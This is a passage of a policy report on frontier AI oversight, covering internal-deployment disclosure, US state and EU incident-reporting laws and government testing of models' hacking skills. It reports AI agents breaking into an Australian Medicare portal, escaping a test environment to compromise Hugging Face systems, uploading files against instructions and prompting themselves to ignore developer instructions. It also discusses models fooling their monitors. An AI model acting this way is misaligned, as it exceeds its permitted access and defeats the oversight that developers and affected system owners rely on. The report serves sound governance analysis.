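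*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., April 2026) proposes what to put in such reports. It counts a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. A definition limited to models that only the developer can use would miss a public model that was also helping to train the next one.

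The paper sorts the questions into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to the company's public ones, where it is well ahead of them, how it scores on tests of AI research and software engineering, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
- **Usage:** which tasks the model does, whether it works unsupervised for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
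- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the model, whether it has tried to fool its own monitors, and how the model scores on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what it would do if the model behaved in a worrying way.

If that is too much to ask at once, Charnock and colleagues would begin with four items: the worrying behaviours the company watches for and its planned response, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of training changes that experts review. They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. The paper also discusses other researchers' idea that a company should report whenever a change undermines its existing argument that internal use is safe. Under that approach, a company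 would need to send only a short confirmation for a quarter in which little had changed.

This is a reasoned proposal, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole. The paper does show that companies can disclose some of this information, because they have done so voluntarily. Anthropic stated that it had used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of development, after setting aside 24 hours for safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug a Codex training run. But the companies chose to publish these facts, and they may be much less willing to reveal how little of a model's work anyone checks.

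Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company had running and how long each had lasted, but gave these questions lower priority. The question about duration seems worth restoring, because it is easy to answer and the answer would show officials directly how long a model had been in use before the public heard of it.

European model reports cover internal use. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision under which the report describes how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But when a report is tied to a model's release, much of the use it describes will already have happened. The chapter also calls for signatories to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, which could catch a problem earlier, provided the company acts on the result or tells someone.

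An October 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the US federal government more of this information by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, DiMolfetta reports. The proposal comes as a federal task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers. The states' summaries concern catastrophic risk, so a company that considers its automated research harmless might have little to put in them. Under the proposal, it would have to disclose its use of AI in research even if it believed that use was safe. Governments need this information to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development.

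### Redactions and false statements

The state laws let a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company needs nobody's approval to do this, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 has no procedure for officials to request the redacted passages, although the attorney general could presumably seek them in a lawsuit. In Illinois, outside auditors will be able to read the unredacted versions from 2028.

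The European approach relies more on the regulator to keep information confidential. Companies send their documents to the AI Office, and the AI Act requires the office to protect the trade secrets in them.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, even if they turn out to be wrong.

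In California, a false statement can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York penalizes false statements and missing documents equally, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same maximum for Illinois. The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers, so they provide no fine for a small developer that lies about a dangerous model, even though the lie is illegal in both states.

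For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of revenue. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The same company could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

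Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use against them later. This argument is more convincing for public documents than for confidential summaries, because a former employee or a rival can spot a false claim in a published framework but won't see a summary in a state office's files. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them.

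### Objections to the reports

A fair criticism of these laws is that they produce paperwork without much information. A company can address all ten topics in general terms, and the basic release report contains almost nothing about danger. California's legislature wrote in the statute that leading companies were already publishing frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so a common minimum was worth having. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. These are both arguments for requiring reports, but they don't settle how much the reports must contain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report that Scott Singer led, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make.

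Outside researchers can help by scoring what companies publish. They could use the ten topics as a checklist, note which answers are specific enough to test, and compare each release report with the framework behind it. They can't do the same for the quarterly summaries. California's annual public reports, due from January 2027, will cover incidents and employees' complaints but need not describe the summaries, even in general terms. New York's office has more freedom because its reports, which start in 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could publish an anonymised count of how many summaries arrived and how many contained test results.

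Companies also worry, with some reason, about trade secrets. The share of computing that a developer gives to internal models reveals its research strategy, and disclosing which family a new model belongs to can alert competitors to a training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues add that rivals who saw a company shift computing towards automated research might race to do the same. They suggest publishing only broad or delayed figures and giving the rest to regulators or trusted outside experts. That deals with most of the commercial objection, but it requires trusting several government offices to keep the same secrets.

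The security objection concerns a smaller set of facts. An attacker, or a misaligned model, could use a detailed description of a company's monitoring to evade it. The paper therefore separates general training methods, which a company can usually describe safely, from the particular classifiers and monitors that catch violations. It also shows how secrecy can leave weaknesses unnoticed. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic could repair because it had given an outsider access. Confidential disclosure to skilled people seems better here than publication or silence, but a disaster agency that receives a description of a monitoring system needs staff who can understand it.

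Companies that must disclose what they find may examine themselves less closely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk for internal governance and suggest that confidential reviews would reduce it. A regulator could also ask which tests a company ran and which it decided against, so that the company could not improve its report by leaving a test out.

Duplicate filing is the easiest objection for governments to remove. A large developer operating in all three states will owe up to twelve confidential summaries a year, four to each office, as well as its European documents. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found the first two state laws closely aligned, with some differences that could affect compliance. Developers can reuse much of the writing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document based mainly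 on the European chapter and partly on SB 53, and a company could use something like it in both Europe and the United States. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of internal reporting to come when a company first lists its internal models, though they did not measure this.

California and New York each let a company satisfy their incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state's office has approved one. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act if the federal rules also required independent audits. These clauses don't cover filings made to another state, but a company can still send the same summary to all three offices on the same day if New York and Illinois agree to the dates it has chosen for California.

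## How incidents are reported to governments

Regular reports cover risks that a developer has foreseen. Governments also need reports of failures because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, even a perfectly designed safety policy can't prevent every serious harm. They add that reports of failures can show officials which problems existing authorities could handle and where they may need new powers.

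Incident reporting has six steps. The developer detects an event and decides whether it meets a legal definition. If it does, a deadline starts, and the developer must report the event to a particular office. Follow-up reports and some form of publication come after that.

A breach in Australia shows how long reporting can take. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI identified the breach in August and emailed a public mailbox to tell the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and how OpenAI had notified the government.

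### Detection

OpenAI found the Australian breach while investigating a different one. In July, its models had escaped a controlled testing environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face. The company then reviewed its older records. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), with AI flagging material for people to examine.

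The Australian breach was detected in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, which was 10 to 40 days after detection. The deadlines in the main frontier laws start only when a developer knows of or suspects an incident, so Australia would have learned of the breach at most 40 days sooner even if the laws required immediate reporting.

The three state laws don't limit how long detection may take. They require a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer identifies incidents, but the developer writes that description itself. Members of the public can report incidents too, although the state offices have no duty to review those reports.

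The European Union's Code of Practice is more demanding. Its signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and other outsiders a clear way to report problems, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. These measures help when someone outside the company notices an incident first, but record-keeping matters more when the evidence is in the developer's own logs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's view that such evidence is scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies should keep records beforehand. OpenAI could find a June breach in August only because it still had the data.

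### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois share one definition. In the text of State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
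- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, which is a high bar. The New York State Senate's text doesn't count a fall in share value toward the $1 billion. Only the deception clause applies before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would have nothing to report under these definitions until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

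The European definition would cover the theft itself. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists fatalities, serious physical or psychological injury, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and major cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that developers should also report incidents before release.

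### Deadlines and recipients

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, calls this a marked departure from California's limit. Illinois has copied New York's limit. In Europe, the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. The two shortest are two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

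| Law | What developers must report | When the deadline begins | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | On discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | On determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
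| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | On learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches | On becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, by severity | The AI Office and national authorities |

All three states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A dangerous event that isn't a critical safety incident doesn't trigger this rule.

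How a law defines the start of the reporting period can matter as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose engineers see signs on a Monday that a model has been deceiving the company's monitors, and confirm it on Friday. In Illinois, the period probably starts on Monday, when the engineers have grounds for a reasonable belief, so the report is due on Thursday, before they have confirmed the deception. In California, the company could say that it discovered the incident on Friday and take 15 days from then. New York's law includes both starting points but doesn't specify which prevails, so a cautious company would count from Monday.

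A company can meet a 72-hour deadline because the first report can be just a few sentences long. State law requires the report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

### Follow-up and publication

A developer in the United States may amend its first report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. The offices must review what developers submit. The laws don't set out what an office should do next, and they give it no express power to order a fix.

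Reports under the European Code are more detailed. They cover the timeline, the harm, who was affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause. The company sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. With this detail, a regulator can look for the same fault at other developers, which would be hard to do with a three-line statement.

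California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised totals once a year. The first totals are due in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and on 1 January 2029 in Illinois. An incident in Illinois in early 2027 could therefore take almost two years to appear in the state's published totals.

### The Medicare breach under each law

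SB 53 was in force in June 2026, but the breach was probably not reportable under it. No death or injury has been publicly reported, and unauthorised access to a statistics portal falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, but an agent that breaks into someone else's portal has not necessarily deceived its developer. If it hid its actions from OpenAI's monitors, the company would still have had to judge whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

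The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. Both states use California's definition, so an identical breach in 2027 would probably not be reportable there either.

The case for a report is strongest in Europe. The AI Act's duties already applied in June, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, the month OpenAI identified the breach. OpenAI has signed the Code, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Code covers cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that access to some statistics files was not a serious breach, that it happened outside the Union, or that the model was not on the European market. The recital's reference to development weakens the last argument, but a regulator would still have to decide the other two.

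The next table shows the reporting deadlines if all four laws applied and the breach was reportable under each. OpenAI identified the breach at some point in August, so the table gives deadlines counted from the first and last days of the month.

| Law | Report due if identified on 1 August | Report due if identified on 31 August | Would the law have required notice to Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
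| California SB 53 | 16 August | 15 September | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| EU AI Act and Code (five-day limit) | 6 August | 5 September | No |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have met only California's deadline, and only if the company had identified the breach on or after 26 August. But a company could have complied with all four laws without telling Australia anything.

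Officials who received a report might have passed it on. California and Illinois let them send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but don't list foreign governments. The US government could then have told the Australian government, but the state laws don't require that. New York's office can share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include a foreign ministry. The European reports go to the Commission and to national authorities within the EU.

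European law handles this differently for high-risk AI systems, under Article 73 of the AI Act. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) aims to align the Article 73 reporting rules with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, and distinguishes them from the duty on general-purpose models. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider of a high-risk system must notify the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, within 15 days at most. The same principle would suit frontier models. Legislators could require a developer whose model enters a system without permission to notify the system's owner and the government of the country concerned, wherever that is.

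Governments would also have to be easy to reach. New York's registration rules give its officials three named contacts at each large developer, but developers need an equivalent contact in government. A published address staffed at all hours would cost little, and companies would then have no excuse for using a public mailbox.

### What OpenAI, Australia and Singapore did next

On 16 September, six days after the email to Australia, OpenAI announced a framework for publishing cases in which its models had acted against their instructions or safety constraints. The Indian Express reports that the company had faced criticism for not disclosing incidents promptly, and that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months late.

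Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it aims to publish within twelve business days.
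- **Larger investigation:** it sets no fixed timetable. This track is for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party.

The Medicare breach would almost certainly have gone on the last of these tracks, so the cases that matter most to other governments have no deadline. Twelve business days is at least 16 calendar days, slightly longer than California allows. The framework is voluntary and its deadlines are for publication, so a government might learn of an incident at the same time as the public. OpenAI has said it is working on separate mechanisms for reporting incidents to the US government.

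Australia has so far responded by negotiating with OpenAI. In mid-October, the two were working on recommendations for formal reporting protocols. Unless Australia makes the protocols law, they will bind OpenAI only as far as it agrees to them, and they will not bind other developers.

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later OpenAI's Lehane promised that the company would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was "confident" that an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

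Confidence triggers a report later than reasonable belief, the standard that New York and Illinois will use. In the example of the engineers, OpenAI's promise would take effect on Friday, after the Illinois deadline had passed on Thursday. Lehane conceded that his company should have told Australia much sooner, but said that some governments want a deep analysis while others want to know at once. Staged reporting could satisfy both. The developer would send a short notice within a day or two, mark what is uncertain, and send the analysis later, much as the European Code already provides.

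The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI supports legislation on incident reporting and, eventually, international standards like those for reporting software vulnerabilities. A company that receives different demands from Australia, Singapore, California and the EU has good reason to want a common rule. The governments would need to make sure it was not simply the weakest of their four sets of demands.

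### Near misses and over-reporting

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. OpenAI published six incidents with its framework, none of which had significant consequences. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI told a group of agents to complete a workbook using only local files. When they struggled to share files, one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. In August, an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra wrote itself prompts telling it to ignore its developer's instructions. OpenAI said the public version had not done this.

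The three state laws probably cover neither event. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers both, because it does not require an incident to have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern, as The Standard (2026) reports. The framework is broader than the laws in this respect, but OpenAI still decides what to publish.

Near misses are useful to governments because there are many more of them than disasters. An agent that uploads a workbook against instructions disregards its limits just as one that breaks into a government portal does. Officials who had seen several such cases might have asked about network access before June. The European Code lists "lawlessness" and collusion with other models among the tendencies developers should consider when assessing risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Near misses are among the best evidence for judging these tendencies.

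A large developer may run huge numbers of agents. If it had to report every one that exceeded its permissions, a small state office could miss a serious case among thousands of trivial ones. Short deadlines make this worse, because a company with 72 hours to decide may report any case it is unsure about to be safe.

Current law, however, seems far more likely to produce too few reports than too many. The definitions exclude almost everything that has happened so far, probably including the Medicare breach. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California, according to National Law Review, but a company that stays silent may never be asked whether it should have reported. The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so one that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

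A government could keep the number of reports manageable by treating incidents that affect outside systems differently from internal failures. A developer would report within a day or two whenever its model had entered, damaged or taken data from somebody else's system. It would report internal near misses in batches, perhaps alongside the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, giving a count for each type and a few detailed examples.

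The counts matter because individual stories can't show how common a problem is. OpenAI warned that its six reports did not indicate how often such incidents happen. Officials could tell whether a new model was worse than the last only if they also knew how many tasks the agents had attempted. Ten unauthorised uploads would be a rate of one in a thousand if the agents had attempted 10,000 tasks, but one in a million if they had attempted 10 million.

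### Confidentiality and the aviation model

Companies report more candidly when they don't expect their reports to be published or to reach prosecutors. Secrecy also helps security, because a full account of how an AI agent escaped could help someone repeat it. The states address these concerns mainly by exempting reports from public records laws. California and Illinois also tell officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to another agency, while New York only permits its office to do so.

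Secrecy gives companies less protection from the government itself. In New York, the office must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties under the same law. The law firm act legal says the Commission does not regard reporting an incident as an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this position will hold.

Aviation deals with this problem by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and publishes alerts. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional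 violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must immediately report accidents to a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board.

AI regulators could borrow this division of labour. Developers and their employees could report near misses to a technical body that cannot issue fines, while serious incidents would go to the regulator under a legal deadline. An engineer who mistakenly gave an agent too much network access might then report it within days instead of staying silent.

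The analogy with aviation is weaker on anonymity. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an account without names could be about any of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an unusual model or a large group of agents might identify the company. The receiving body would have to publish less detail, or wait until the company had fixed the fault.

Pilots also report mostly on their own flights, whereas the Medicare breach happened on someone else's system. Confidentiality can protect the engineer who reports such a breach and the technical details. But it is a poor reason to keep the breach from the system's owner, who may need to fix the vulnerability and find out which files the agent accessed.

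## How governments test models themselves

Developers can report only the risks they have looked for. A government that tests a model itself can look for other risks and check some of the developer's claims. Two government bodies do much of this work. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

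Both institutes try to test models before the public can use them, which is known as pre-deployment testing. The work starts with an agreement and ends with a report to officials. Choices the testers and the developer make along the way affect what the final score means.

### Access agreements

Developers want assurances before they let outsiders use an unreleased model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the usual ones: confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection of intellectual property and against rogue insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. Testers need to know how long they will have the model, which version they will get, whether its safeguards will be on, and whether they may publish the results.

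CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says these five companies are all the major US frontier developers, but the list omits Meta. The tests cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

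NIST, CAISI's parent body, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements allow testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, including some of unreleased leading models. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, because NIST did not say how many models they covered or how long CAISI had with each.

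### Versions and safeguards

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. A government may test one checkpoint while customers later receive another, so a report should record which one the testers used.

The test report should also record which safeguards were on. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that block them. A test with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could do, while a test with them off measures what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Officials need both measurements because a large difference between them means that public safety depends on the safeguards working.

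Testing the safeguards is difficult because the answers to many dangerous questions also have innocent uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. One question was about synthesising a protein through a process that could make either a helpful or a harmful material. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

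Testing a model with one question at a time can also make its safeguards look stronger than they are, because the model may refuse at first and then comply as the user rewords the request or gradually changes the context. Anthropic made a similar criticism of single-question tests and refusal rates in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

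### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, and has had to keep making the tests harder. It began by asking chatbots questions, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model passed 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges in April 2026. No model had passed any of them before April 2025.

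Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the system to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take humans 20 hours.

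AISI told each model to carry out the attack and gave it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also includes results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

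| Model | Published | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 attempts | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The AI Security Institute has also found models acting outside the limits of its tests, so any government that runs such tests must be able to contain the models.

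### Scoring

The number of finished attacks is simple to count, but it can change abruptly. If a model has the same chance of getting through each of the 32 steps, and a single failure ends the attempt, a 96.3% chance per step gives it a 30% chance of finishing (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). Raising the chance per step to 98.4% doubles that to 60%. In real attempts a model can retry a step, but small gains in reliability can still take it from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time.

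Officials get earlier warning from the average number of steps a model completes than from whether it finishes the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but completed 16 steps on average, so officials could see that models were already getting halfway through the attack. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps.

Ten attempts are also a small sample. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten are consistent with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, is therefore useful additional evidence that it was better.

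AISI uses a different score, the time horizon, to follow progress over several years. It records or estimates how long an expert would need for each of its shorter hacking tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted.

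These estimates depend heavily on how long the tasks take human experts. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people had been timed on those. AISI also checked whether any one model was driving the trend before Mythos Preview. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it left out.

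The AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience in chemistry and biology. The experts scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. Models have far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. Laboratory work takes more than answering questions, so AISI also tests whether models can write experimental procedures and work out why an experiment failed.

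### What the attack result says about real-world risk

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. A criminal would first need a capable model without effective safeguards and a way into the network, and the attack would then have to succeed before anyone stopped it. AISI's range only tests whether the model can complete the attack when nobody is trying to stop it.

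The range had no active defenders, lacked security software that many companies use, and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. On a monitored network, however, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack.

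The result could also understate the danger. Mythos Preview kept getting further as AISI let it use more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. AISI expected it to improve with more tokens than that, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

A failure can be harder to interpret than a success. The April checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary computing part of Cooling Tower, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. That failure was therefore not evidence that factories were safe, and they may not have been. The newer checkpoint finished the range a month later.

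Test results also help governments judge how long they have to prepare before the abilities found in closed models spread to open-weight ones. Developers keep control of closed models, but attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had tested and was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. If the latest gap holds, a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model has only a few months to strengthen defences before attackers can run an open-weight model with a similar ability.

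### Reports to companies, officials and the public

A developer can use the results to fix its model before release. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the aims of CAISI's agreements. Government specialists may also take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* names Jade Leung as both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, so she can take test results directly to the Prime Minister. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. After the April test, AISI urged organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. These measures also help against human attackers, so the advice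 is useful even if the simulation exaggerates what the model could do.

AISI publishes scores, comparisons with other models and the main weaknesses of its tests. Its April account leaves out the terms of access and whether the models' safeguards were on. Readers can therefore compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, but cannot tell how much help a paying customer would have got from either.

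CAISI used to publish reports too. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause them while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. They had not resumed by November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which also raised concerns about the centre's independence. As a result, the British government gives the public more information about American models than the US government does.

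### The White House testing framework

Executive Order 14409 created a second route for testing in the United States. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, in consultation with other officials. Gizmodo reports that NIST had only a consulting role and that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

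The order sets out the process in broad terms:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold for "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
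4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official also did not explain how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The next day, White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. Sources told Axios that the White House had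 no plans to publish it, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that even allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Governments have good reasons to keep some tests and results secret. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and attackers might learn from detailed results. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning their scores rise without a matching rise in ability. Scale therefore held back DualChem questions.

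But a government can keep the test questions secret and still publish its procedures. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its ranges and scores and has released some of its evaluation software. The White House could similarly publish how long tests last, who may see the results and how companies can join. Small developers can hardly prepare for a process without seeing its rules, and critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) warn that secrecy may give the companies inside the process a head start.

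### Short access and outgrown tests

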